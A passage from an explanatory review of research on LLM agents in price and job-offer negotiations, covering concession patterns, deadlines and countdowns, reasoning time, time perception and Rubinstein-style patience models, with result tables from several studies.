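| People | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 5.6 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 5.0 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 6.2 | $228,500 |
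| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 5.3 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 5.8 | $226,300 |

The model sellers paced their concessions much as human sellers did, but the model buyers differed from human buyers, who made most of their concessions in a short burst. The model buyers conceded less and spread their concessions out. The results were similar when the two sides could exchange only numbers.

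GPT-4.1-mini's buyer typically paid $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, and so took the whole surplus. A buyer who starts at $225,000 and gets the house for that price has hardly conceded anything, so its concession curve is flat, with no burst. Shah and colleagues interpret the flat curve as a sign of over-compliance, which seems less likely given these prices. The sellers made the concessions, and their timing looked the most human, so the shape of a concession curve is evidently a poor guide to who is winning.

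The fitted curves are also unreliable. The negotiations lasted five or six turns on average, so each curve had four parameters but only a handful of offers to fit at most. The paper also describes the rigidity index in a second way, as the share of turns in which an agent doesn't concede, which is a different quantity. The broad contrast between human and model buyers may well hold despite these problems, but small differences between models probably don't mean much.

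The same researchers then changed the instructions to put one or both sides in a strong or weak bargaining position. The weak buyer had young children, no other house in view and a wife who wanted to move as soon as possible. The strong buyer was an investor with several alternatives and no hurry. Pressure had no consistent effect on when the models conceded, though one would expect it to make them concede sooner. When the prompt included details of the house, the o4-mini buyer's concessions were burstiest in the scenario where it held the advantage. GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, while GPT-4.1-nano's never fell below $233,800.

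These scenarios are weak evidence about time pressure in particular, because they always paired hurry with poor alternatives. The buyers' prompts also gave a target price of $225,000, which was the seller's secret limit. A buyer that opened at $225,000 and stayed there may simply have been following its instructions.

Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which is limited evidence for such a general claim. By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a 2026 comparison of more than 30 models in over 5,000 games, found that more capable agents increased the total gains and also took more of them from weaker agents. Those games were about allocating items, treaties and budgets, so the results don't show how the models would time their concessions when bargaining over a single price.

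### A tournament with a ten-round limit

Bergemann and colleagues ran a much larger contest between five models released in 2025: o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each model bargained as buyer and as seller against every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The results below come from the 400 listings in which a surplus existed. The seller always went first, and each negotiation could last up to ten rounds. The sample transcripts count each turn as a round, so each side had about five turns.

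Buyers that conceded less tended to get more of the surplus and reach deals more often. o3 conceded the least, giving up an average of 47% of its remaining room per round. It got 47% of the surplus and reached a deal in 98% of negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the most, at 67% per round. It got 24% of the surplus and reached a deal in 86% of negotiations. The other three models fell between them, in the same order on all three measures.

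Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer, yet it closed the fewest deals. It walked away more often, and its negotiations were the shortest, averaging 5.7 rounds. This may be because a buyer that gives up two-thirds of its remaining room at each step soon has almost nothing left to offer, and can only quit if the seller is still asking for more.

The pace of concession alone doesn't explain much about a seller's share of the surplus. o3 conceded the fastest and still got the largest share, because it opened at a much higher price. The table shows each model's average opening price and concession rate. It also shows what the bicycle's seller, with a limit of 100, would be asking after opening at the average price and making two average concessions.

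| Seller | Opening price ÷ limit | Room conceded per round | Asking price after two concessions | Share of surplus | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.04 | 55% | 141 | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.06 | 43% | 134 | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.07 | 52% | 125 | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14 | 54% | 124 | 58% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.97 | 50% | 124 | 50% | 92% |

The calculation is rough, but it gives nearly the same ranking as the surplus shares. o3 opened very high and then conceded quickly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro opened like the others and conceded slowly. Their results were similar, but o3 lost fewer deals. A large concession from an extreme price may look generous to the buyer even though the new price is still high.

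The effect of patience was less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the longest negotiations, about 7.1 rounds in both roles, and did well in both. But as a buyer, DeepSeek-V3 negotiated slightly longer than o3 and got a much smaller share. The evidence that patience helps is stronger for people. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Matthew Backus and others of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers paid lower prices.

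The counterparty also made a large difference. As a seller, o3 took 88% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68% from a copy of itself. In listings where no deal could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time, and o3 never did.

These associations come from comparing five models that differ in many ways besides their pace, and nobody tested the same model at two different concession speeds. The tournament also partly measures how well each model followed the prompt's advice to open aggressively and taper its concessions. The concession rates come only from negotiations that ended in a deal.

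Sellers took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute to the advantage of naming the first price. The rules may also have favored sellers. If each turn is a round and the seller opens, the buyer has the tenth and last turn, so the seller's offer in round 9 is the last one that can be accepted. Repeating the experiment with the buyer opening would help to separate the two explanations.

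### Teaching a model to hold out, then to close

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to see whether they could learn to bargain better. The models first learned to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's turns from negotiations against itself. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many negotiations and training makes the more highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The opponent in this second stage was always GPT-4.1.

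The table shows how often each model then reached a deal with GPT-4.1 when a surplus existed, followed by its share of the surplus in those deals.

| Model and role | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B buyer | 97%, 23% | 72%, 45% | 96%, 22% |
| 14B seller | 97%, 39% | 49%, 58% | 99%, 40% |
| 8B buyer | 70%, 22% | 86%, 41% | 70%, 20% |
| 8B seller | 80%, 33% | 70%, 61% | 78%, 32% |

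Imitation led the models to hold out for larger shares. Their shares rose sharply in all four cases, but they made fewer deals in three of them. The exception was the 8B buyer, which had bargained so poorly before that imitation improved both its share and its number of deals. Reinforcement learning then trained the models to close deals, and both measures returned almost exactly to their original levels. The pattern was much the same against o3-mini, which was not used as an opponent in training.

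Whether holding out was worthwhile depends on how many deals it lost. If we multiply the two percentages to count failed negotiations as zero, imitation raised the 14B buyer's average share from 23% to 32%, but lowered the 14B seller's from 38% to 29% because more than half of the seller's negotiations failed. The other side also got nothing from each failed negotiation.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward for the reversal. A model received its share of the surplus if it made a deal and nothing if it didn't, and it also got some credit for valid and consistent moves. Walking away was therefore never rewarded, even when the only deal on offer would lose money, and a losing deal carried no extra penalty. This fits the results for the 8B seller. In listings without a surplus, it made losing deals with GPT-4.1 4% of the time before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement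 learning.

It doesn't fully explain the lost surplus, though. When there was a surplus, the average reward was the same product of deal rate and share, and the models scored higher on it after imitation than after reinforcement learning in three of the four cases. A model that had fully maximised its reward would have kept some of its firmness. Perhaps closing quickly was easier to learn from a single opponent, and training stopped before the models found anything better. They did learn to finish in fewer rounds as reinforcement learning went on.

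The order of the training stages matters to buyers and developers because two agents based on the same model can concede at very different speeds, depending on what their developers rewarded last. An agent with a high deal rate may reach those deals only by giving in.

### Do LLM agents wait for the deadline?

The main studies report the average number of rounds that LLM pairs negotiated. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the averages ranged from 5.7 to 7.1 out of a possible ten rounds, depending on the model and role. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, the average was 2.98 out of ten. The best evidence would be a chart of the rounds in which pairs reached agreement, like the second-by-second records of human deals, but these studies don't provide one.

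An average number of rounds can hide a cluster of negotiations that end in the last round. If some negotiations end in round 2 and the rest in round 10, an average of 6.5 means that more than half went to the last round. This pattern is unlikely, but the tournament's averages don't exclude it. Liang and Xu's average is low enough that at most 22% of negotiations could have lasted until the tenth round, even if all the rest ended in the first. By contrast, most deals in the three-minute reverse ultimatum game came in the last 20 seconds. However, most of Liang and Xu's agents had a reason to hurry, since delay reduced the value of their deals.

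Shah and colleagues' models took about as many turns as people did, but we can learn little about deadlines from this because the published prompts didn't mention one.

So the published averages suggest that LLM agents usually settle early or in the middle, with no sign of a last-minute rush. The tournament's averages are also about what one would expect from agents that follow a simple habit, such as giving up half of their remaining room on each turn. Suppose the bicycle's seller and buyer both do this. The seller asks for 200, the buyer offers 80, the seller asks for 150, the buyer offers 120, and the seller asks for 125. The buyer was about to offer 140, so they accept on the sixth turn. Neither has considered the limit of ten. Concessions that shrink in this way come mostly at the start, so a prompt that recommends them in effect recommends an early deal.

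Other experiments script the timing more openly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) changed the agents' prompt during the negotiation, instructing them to discuss their preferences in the first few turns and to propose a complete deal from turn 6. From turn 16 onwards, if an offer was on the table, the instruction was to "CONVERGE toward a deal!" In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test in which LLMs bargain against a simulated counterparty, the counterparty's deadline pressure grows with the square root of the share of rounds used, so it reaches 71% of its maximum halfway through. The timing of a deal in such negotiations could reflect the model's own judgement, the wording of its prompt or the formula that sets its opponent's deadline pressure. Only an experiment that changes the deadline and keeps the rest fixed can separate these explanations.

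## Limits on rounds and limits on the clock

Sehgal and colleagues tested whether LLM agents take deadlines into account by having pairs of agents negotiate the same job offer hundreds of times, changing the deadline and little else. Most of the tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT in November 2025. Pairs using this model almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of messages, but usually ran out of time when it was a number of seconds. A running countdown only partly solved the problem.

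### Seven issues in six minutes

In the task, a hiring manager and a job candidate negotiate over salary, start date, location, vacation, training budget, the first salary review and the start of insurance. Each has a private table showing how many points every possible term is worth. On salary, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a rise from $39,000 to $41,000 moves 1,200 points from the manager to the candidate. Other issues allow a trade. The candidate gains 4,000 points from ten days of vacation, and the manager loses only 1,200. The manager gains 4,000 points from a start on 1 August instead of 1 October, and the candidate loses 1,200. If each concedes the issue it cares about less, both end up with more points.

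Either side can also leave for an outside option worth 4,500 points. Going by the tables, the best possible deal is worth 23,800 points to the two sides together. GPT-5.1-chat-latest's first offers had an average combined value of about 20,100, more than twice the 9,000 from the two outside options. So the agents found valuable terms almost immediately, and much of the remaining difficulty was agreeing how to divide the points.

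Each pair of agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and both agents knew that each message used up time at 150 words a minute. Some pairs were told only the total time at the start, while others were also shown a running countdown. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs in each combination made a deal.

| Time limit | Deadline stated once | Countdown every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0 | 8 |
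| 300 seconds | 1 | 33 |
| 360 seconds | 11 | 56 |

Overall, the countdown raised the deal rate from 4% to 32%, with little visible change in the bargaining. Messages were slightly shorter (87 words instead of 93), and pairs exchanged slightly more of them (7.3 on average instead of 6.7). The total value of the first and last offers hardly changed. But the agents agreed more readily, with 4.5% of messages leading to an agreement, compared with 0.6% without the countdown. For offers worth the same to the recipient under the same time limit, the countdown made the odds of acceptance about six times higher.

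But the total value of an offer can't show whether the agents also conceded faster. If the manager improves the salary offer by one step, 1,200 points move from the manager to the other side and the total stays the same. An agent could give up thousands of points as time ran out without changing the total.

### Five messages are enough

Sehgal and colleagues then replaced the clock with a cap on the number of messages the two sides could send between them. With a cap of five, 99% of the pairs made a deal. With caps of six, seven, eight and nine, the rates were 98%, 99%, 100% and 99%. In each of the five negotiations that failed, one agent chose its outside option before the messages ran out.

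The time limits allowed about as many messages as the round limits did. At 150 words a minute, a 93-word message takes 37 seconds, so 240 seconds is enough for six messages and 360 seconds for nine. The actual number of messages was somewhat lower because the clock also ran while the model generated its text. The shortest limit still left room for about five messages, but without a countdown, none of the 100 pairs reached an agreement in that time.

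The same model could therefore finish in five messages, but by default it took longer. Its default pace was visible in a version without the speaking delay, where time passed only while the models generated text. When the deadline was stated once, 1% of pairs made a deal under a 30-second limit, 83% under a 60-second limit, and all did with two minutes or more. The countdown raised the 30-second rate to 84% and the 60-second rate to 96%. The agent seems to bargain at its usual speed and succeed if the deadline is far enough away, but that speed isn't fixed, since a cap on messages makes it speed up.

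A message cap may work better than a countdown because the agent doesn't have to convert seconds into messages. An agent that reads "137 seconds left" has to work out that it has time for three more messages of the usual length, two of its own and one from the other side. With 40 seconds left, a 93-word counteroffer leaves the counterparty about three seconds to answer, enough for seven words. By then, an agent that wants a deal should accept or be very brief. Sehgal and colleagues note that the two kinds of limit differ in other ways too. For example, an agent under a message cap loses nothing by arguing at length. Because the conditions don't match exactly, they treat the comparison as suggestive evidence about the cause.

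Near-perfect deal rates also don't mean that the agents bargained well, because an agent can reach a deal by accepting almost anything. Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026) summarise their study *Talking terms* in *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*. In the study, LLM suppliers and retailers negotiated a wholesale price and an order quantity. Compared with people in a 2021 experiment by Davis and Hyndman, the LLM agents were keener to agree, and they tended to accept less profitable terms when production was expensive. The researchers think the agents short-sightedly treated any deal as better than none. If the hiring agents share this tendency, stubbornness probably doesn't explain their failures under time limits.

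### Countdowns, reminders and urgency

An agent might ignore a deadline because it loses track of the original instruction as the conversation grows, because it fails to work out how much time has passed, or because it has the information but does not change its behaviour. Sehgal and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by changing what the agents read on each turn.

One version replaced the countdown with a fixed line, "Deadline approaching--act with urgency", before every message from the other side. The line contained no numbers and was untrue for the first few messages. Agents given this line had less information about the time but reached more deals than agents given the countdown, most clearly with the 360-second limit, so a lack of that information can't be the whole problem. The urgency line was in effect an instruction, so agents didn't have to work out what 137 seconds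 meant for their next move, as they did with the countdown.

The urgency line is an imperfect remedy because it pushes an agent towards accepting an offer whether or not the offer is good, and a deal rate doesn't show what the agent gave up. A counterparty could also write the same words when there is no hurry.

The researchers tested two more versions on three models. In the first, the agents were reminded of the total time on every turn, but not told how much remained. In the second, the instructions told the agents that before each reply they should calculate the time left by estimating the number of words exchanged so far, dividing by 2.5 words a second and subtracting the result from the total. After 400 words, for example, 160 seconds have passed, which leaves 80 of the 240 seconds.

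The table shows the percentage of pairs that made a deal, averaged over the three time limits. The first three rows come from one batch of runs and the last three from another.

| What the agents read | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline stated once | 40.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 |
| Total time repeated every turn | 47.3 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| Countdown every turn | 68.0 | 23.0 | 28.0 |
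| Deadline stated once | 43.3 | 1.7 | 16.3 |
| Instruction to calculate the time left | 55.7 | 35.7 | 14.3 |
| Countdown every turn | 70.3 | 23.7 | 35.3 |

Repeating the total time helped two of the models a little, but much less than the countdown did, so forgetting the deadline explains only a small part of the failures. When instructed to calculate the time left, GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with its own estimate than with an exact countdown, perhaps because working out the time prompted it to reason about what to do next. GPT-4.1 improved less than it had with the countdown, and GPT-5-mini did not improve.

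The calculation may have taken GPT-5-mini more time than it saved. Without the speaking delay, its pairs made deals 95% to 98% of the time when they read the deadline once. With the instruction to calculate, the rate fell to 21% under a 240-second limit, 52% under 300 seconds and 60% under 360 seconds. Sehgal and colleagues conclude only that the speaking delay can't be the sole cause. A likely cause is that a model trying to count every word in the conversation generates a lot of reasoning first, while the clock runs.

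None of these cues converted the remaining time into a number of messages for the agent. The software around a model could easily do this by dividing the remaining time by the average time per message and displaying something like "about three messages left". This seems more promising than displaying seconds alone, given how well the same model handled a cap of five.

Both agents in a pair always received the same kind of cue, so the experiments show how the cue affects the chance of a deal but not which agent benefits. An agent with a countdown might do worse than a counterparty without one if the time pressure leads it to concede first, or better if it uses the countdown to time the last offer.

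### Long messages and long reasoning

The countdown's effect varied widely across the ten configurations that Sehgal and colleagues tested, all based on models released in 2025. The table shows the percentage of pairs that made a deal, followed by averages from the runs with the deadline stated once. Reasoning tokens are the words and parts of words that a model generates before its message but does not send.

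| Model | Deadline once | Countdown | Messages per negotiation | Words per message | Reasoning tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7 | 72.0 | 5.8 | 106 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0 | 32.3 | 6.7 | 93 | 65 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3 | 31.7 | 7.7 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3 | 26.7 | 3.8 | 99 | 1,498 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 153 | 615 |
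| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 141 | 1,792 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 49 | 2,555 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 216 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, very high reasoning | 0.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 142 | 785 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 208 | 0 |

No configuration did worse with the countdown, but the difference was statistically significant for only five of the ten. The six configurations that averaged fewer than 3.5 messages made deals less than 4% of the time even with the countdown. They had time for little more than an offer, a counteroffer and one reply, so knowing how much time was left could hardly have helped.

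The agents ran out of time either by writing long messages or by reasoning at length. GPT-5.1 did very little reasoning but wrote 216 words per message, which takes 86 seconds to speak. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B wrote short messages but spent most of its time reasoning before it wrote them. Pairs of these agents exchanged an average of 94 words, or 37 seconds of speech, yet still used up limits of at least 240 seconds. With reasoning switched off, the same model sent four times as many messages.

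Sehgal and colleagues set aside GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B because pairs of these models exchanged too few messages to show much about their sense of time. They think Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed for a different reason, probably because it is weak at bargaining. Its first offers without reasoning give some support for this, since they were worth only about half as much in total as GPT-4.1's. But its messages were also among the longest, and the researchers report the message caps only for GPT-5.1-chat-latest. A run in which Claude had nine messages and no clock would show whether it could bargain well enough.

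Qwen3-8B without reasoning also did less well than its deal rate suggests. Its messages were short, which left its pairs time to make a deal in nearly a third of the negotiations without a countdown, but apparently not to work out good terms. Their final offers averaged only about 9,100 points in total, roughly the value of the two outside options.

In the researchers' second scenario, a start-up negotiates eight issues with an animator. Under limits of up to eight minutes, GPT-5.1-chat-latest made no deals when the deadline was stated once, and made deals in at most 5% of negotiations with the countdown. The difference is in the same direction as in the first scenario, but with so few deals it adds little evidence.

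### What reasoning costs when time is short

Reasoning usually helps a model choose better, but it takes time, so a developer has to weigh better decisions against fewer decisions made before the deadline. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, measured this trade-off on decisions simpler than bargaining, with models available in November 2026. In a simulated laboratory, a model had to accept or reject a sample before a deadline, and the software rejected the sample if the answer came late. A bargaining agent with seconds left to answer an offer is in much the same position, since accepting late has the same result as rejecting.

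Accepting a good sample earned 1 point and accepting a bad one lost 1 point. With 60 seconds to answer, Claude Haiku 5.5 gained an average of 0.123 points per decision by reasoning first. With 2.1 seconds, it gained 0.005, because only 54.5% of the reasoned answers arrived in time.

In another test, with 1,200 decisions, the researchers collected answers under a 60-second limit and then checked which would have met a 2.1-second deadline. Late answers from Haiku's reasoning mode were worth 0.25 points more than an automatic rejection, while timely ones were worth only 0.05 points more. The model decides how much to reason in this mode, and 96% of its timely answers involved no reasoning. The test can't show whether reasoning made the late answers more valuable, because harder decisions may have taken longer and also had more at stake.

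This makes it easy to overestimate the value of reasoning in a negotiation. Suppose that reasoning before a reply would earn the bicycle's buyer an extra 8 dollars on average, made up of 2 dollars on the half of the replies that are easy and quick and 14 dollars on the half that are hard and slow. If the deadline cuts off the slow half, one might expect the buyer to keep half of the average gain, or 4 dollars. In fact the buyer keeps only half of 2 dollars, or 1. Barazandeh and colleagues give the size of the error as

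t(1 − t)(L − E)

where t is the share of answers that arrive in time, L is the average gain from the late answers and E the average gain from the early ones. For the buyer, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 12, or 3 dollars.

Stronger models slow down more when a decision is hard. Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 2.8 seconds on easy samples and 7.8 on hard ones, while Claude Fable 5.1 went from 1.3 seconds to 10.2. One delay of a few seconds matters little in a six-minute negotiation, but the delay recurs on every turn, and a seven-issue contract gives the agent more to reason about than a yes-or-no decision.

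The delay also depends on how busy the computers are. When Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor, the share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79% with eight simultaneous requests to 1.4% with 56. A firm could cause this kind of rush if its agents all bargain towards the same closing time. One remedy is to request a quick answer and a reasoned one together, and use the quick one if the other is late. On recorded answers, this slightly outperformed either method alone and used 1.78 times the resources of reasoning alone, but a live test was inconclusive. A bargaining agent could similarly have an acceptance ready while it works on a counteroffer.

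### Can a language model tell the time?

In an earlier version of their paper, Sehgal and colleagues concluded that LLMs systematically lack awareness of time. After further tests, they concluded only that the models' response to deadlines is fragile and depends on the model and on how the deadline is presented. The weaker conclusion fits the evidence better. The agents in the main experiment didn't need an internal clock to estimate the time well, because speech took up most of it and their context included both the speaking pace and all the words. GPT-5.1-chat-latest could use this information well when instructed to, but apparently did not try to use it without that instruction.

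Models misjudge how long they take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to predict how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or a summary. GPT-5's typical estimate was six times too long and GPT-4o's was nearly four times too long. Their estimates after finishing were also too long. GPT-4o, for example, estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8.

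These overestimates of elapsed time don't seem to be the main reason the agents ran out of time in the failed hiring negotiations. An agent that thinks more time has passed than really has should hurry and settle early, but these agents behaved as if they had time to spare. The comparison is imperfect because Garikaparthi measured the time a model takes to generate text, whereas most of the time in the negotiations was spent on imaginary speech.

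There is also evidence that LLMs have some ability to estimate time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs can connect the amount of text they generate with the passing of time, and that this ability varies with how well a model reasons. According to Sehgal and colleagues, the same study found that models give shorter answers when a user is in a hurry.

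More recent models have better tools for keeping time, but only some use them well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents that could look up the time to work on tasks for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. On the shortest request for each task, Fable overran in 79% of those runs. In one run with a limit of 75 seconds, it reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, and answered after fifteen.

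Even the best of these agents relied on outside cues to judge elapsed time. When the researchers asked how long a finished task had taken, Sol's typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.07. After they removed timestamps and other traces of time from the record, Sol's typical estimate was off by a factor of more than five, and the other two agents' by about 2.6. A bargaining agent that sees only messages and offers also lacks these cues, unless the software adds the time.

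An agent may still adjust its work to a time limit. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave agents engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. They also ran six models with limits as short as 1/128 of the full time, or under four minutes for an eight-hour task. The Claude models stopped on their own after about the same share of the time at every limit, so they evidently took the limit into account. With the full time, GPT-6 Astra used 95% of it on average and Claude Fable 5.2 used 86%, and in 91% of all runs the agent submitted its work before time ran out.

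These tasks have no counterparty, however. An agent that designs an aircraft controls nearly all of its own time and can submit whatever it has at the end. A negotiator needs the other side's agreement and shares the clock with someone who may talk for as long as they like. Given the newer results, current models would probably do better in the hiring task than those of 2025, especially with a clock, but the results don't show by how much.

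We also don't know how people would do on this task, because Sehgal and colleagues ran no human pairs. Everyone in the reverse ultimatum game described earlier could see a clock, so those results are fairly compared only with LLM agents that have a countdown. People who read once that they had 240 seconds, and then negotiated seven issues in a room without a clock, might lose track of the time as well. Repeating the task with people, and hiding the clock from half of them, would show how much of the problem is specific to language models.

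## The cost of delay and patience set in the prompt

In a negotiation, the side that loses less by waiting can refuse more offers. Researchers can use Rubinstein's bargaining model to calculate how much that advantage should be worth, and judge LLM agents against the result. But an LLM agent's patience is set only by a number or an adjective in its prompt, so the agent may be responding either to what its principal would lose from delay or just to the wording.

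### How patience divides a surplus

In Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two parties make alternating offers. Both know how much there is to divide, and there is no last round. The first proposer's share of the surplus is

(1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2)

where δ1 is the first proposer's discount factor and δ2 is the responder's.

The formula follows because a proposer only has to offer what the other side could get by refusing. Suppose the bicycle's seller goes first and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. Let x be the share that either side gets when it proposes. A buyer who refuses can propose in the next round and get x, which is worth 0.9x now. The seller therefore offers the buyer 0.9x and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − 0.9x, which makes x about 53%. If the discount factors differ, the same reasoning gives one equation for each proposer, and solving both gives the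 formula.

| Seller's discount factor | Buyer's discount factor | Seller's share | Price of the bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | $132 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 71% | $143 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 36% | $121 |

Going first is worth little when both sides are equally patient, but a small difference in patience moves the price by about ten dollars.

Rubinstein also considered parties who pay a fixed amount for each round, which makes the result much more extreme. If each round costs the seller 1 dollar and the buyer 2, a seller who goes first gets the whole surplus of 60 dollars. If the costs are reversed, the seller gets only 1 dollar. The split therefore depends on whether delay costs a principal a percentage of the deal or a flat fee.

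### Why anyone would wait

When the parties in Rubinstein's model have discount factors, they agree at once because the seller can work out the least the buyer would accept and offers exactly that. The threat of delay determines the price even though neither party actually delays.

This no longer holds when the limits are private. A seller who doesn't know whether the buyer's limit is 120 or 160 can't calculate the right offer, and the buyer may bluff. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) explain in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* that the parties may need a costly dispute to show credibly how strong their positions are. Refusing an offer is more convincing than talk because a buyer with a lot to gain loses the most by refusing.

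*Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992) models a buyer and a seller who both have private information. Buyers and sellers who expect a small gain show it by waiting before they make an offer, while those who expect a large gain concede sooner. They eventually make every worthwhile deal, but some deals come late. Some delay between two LLM agents could therefore be good bargaining, and researchers have to calculate the best play for a particular negotiation to judge how much delay is too much.

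### Nine models and a computed equilibrium

Liang and Xu studied negotiations over a supply contract. A seller makes a product for 30 dollars a unit, a buyer resells it for 60, and they negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The researchers calculated a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other side's offers.

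In this equilibrium, a buyer who goes first reveals the level of demand through the opening offer, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round 2. The seller infers from the refusal that demand is low. Private information therefore adds a round in a quarter of cases, for an average of 1.25 rounds.

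The study covered 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In the main 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained against a copy of itself, and each agent's prompt included both discount factors. The pairs nearly always agreed and achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus before counting delay, but they took 2.98 rounds on average.

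| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Average rounds | Surplus lost to delay | Buyer's share | Buyer's share in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.39 | 21% | 52% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.09 | 32% | 51% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.63 | 34% | 40% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.82 | 30% | 71% | 91% |

The agents lost between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus to delay, whereas equilibrium play would have lost less than 5%. They settled sooner when waiting was more expensive, but still far too late. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 who settles in the third round keeps only 16% of the profit that the same deal would have brought in the first.

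Stronger models took longer and made better contracts. The strongest group averaged 3.25 rounds and achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus before accounting for delay, compared with 2.75 rounds and 91.0% for the weakest. After accounting for it, both groups kept about 65%. Qwen3-Max was the slowest model, at 3.75 rounds, and fell from 98.7% to 50.8%, while the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash took 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%. The stronger models' extra rounds were a mistake only if the delay would really have left someone worse off.

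Part of the delay came from poor opening offers. Sellers who went first proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand, which suited neither kind of buyer. Negotiations took just as long when the buyer went first and opened close to the right quantity, but those pairs spent the extra rounds haggling over the price.

Negotiations got shorter when Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high. The average fell from 2.95 rounds to 2.53, and the surplus left after delay rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. Thinking longer before each round was worthwhile because only rounds reduced the surplus, whereas under a clock limit the thinking time would have counted too.

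### How much patience explains

Liang and Xu's analysis of the buyer's share covered four factors: the stated discount factors, the level of demand, who went first and how capable the model was. Together they explained only 15% of the variation. The discount factors, which represent patience, accounted for 90% of that, or about 14% of the total. Most of the variation therefore came from something else, including chance. The analysis left out the model's developer, although the buyer's average share ranged from 40% for OpenAI's models to 70% for Alibaba's.

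The shares also stayed much closer to an even split than the equilibrium predicts. Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved the buyer's share, but the share hardly changed. It dropped clearly only at 0.4, and even then the buyer kept three times as much as in equilibrium. The agents seem to start from a roughly even split and depart from it only when one side is obviously in a weak position.

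### Removing the cost of delay

Liang and Xu also ran 540 negotiations with no cost of delay. They removed the discount factors, the word "patience" and every reference to time pressure, but kept the ten-round cap. The average negotiation lengthened from 3.39 rounds, with both discount factors at 0.9, to 4.02, and the share of pairs agreeing in the first round fell from 8.5% to 4.3%. Some models changed much more than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 2.77 rounds to 4.62, and Qwen3-Max only from 3.70 to 3.82. The quality of the contracts stayed the same.

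These negotiations are a better test of the deadline effect than the main ones, because the agents lost nothing by waiting. The side with the tenth offer could have held out for it, yet most pairs settled long before then. Given the average round of agreement and how few deals came in the first round, at most about a quarter could have come in the tenth.

The change in pace is harder to interpret because, as Liang and Xu point out, they removed the formula for the loss, the idea of patience and the hint that time matters all at once. An agent would slow down after this change whether it had been calculating the loss from delay or only responding to the prompt's wording about impatience.

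### The principal's patience and the agent's

In Rubinstein's model, a party's discount factor both measures what it loses by waiting and determines how it bargains. Liang and Xu separate these two roles for LLM agents. The principal's economic patience depends on real delays, such as the days a manager takes to approve a contract, while the agent's strategic patience is whatever number the principal puts in the prompt.

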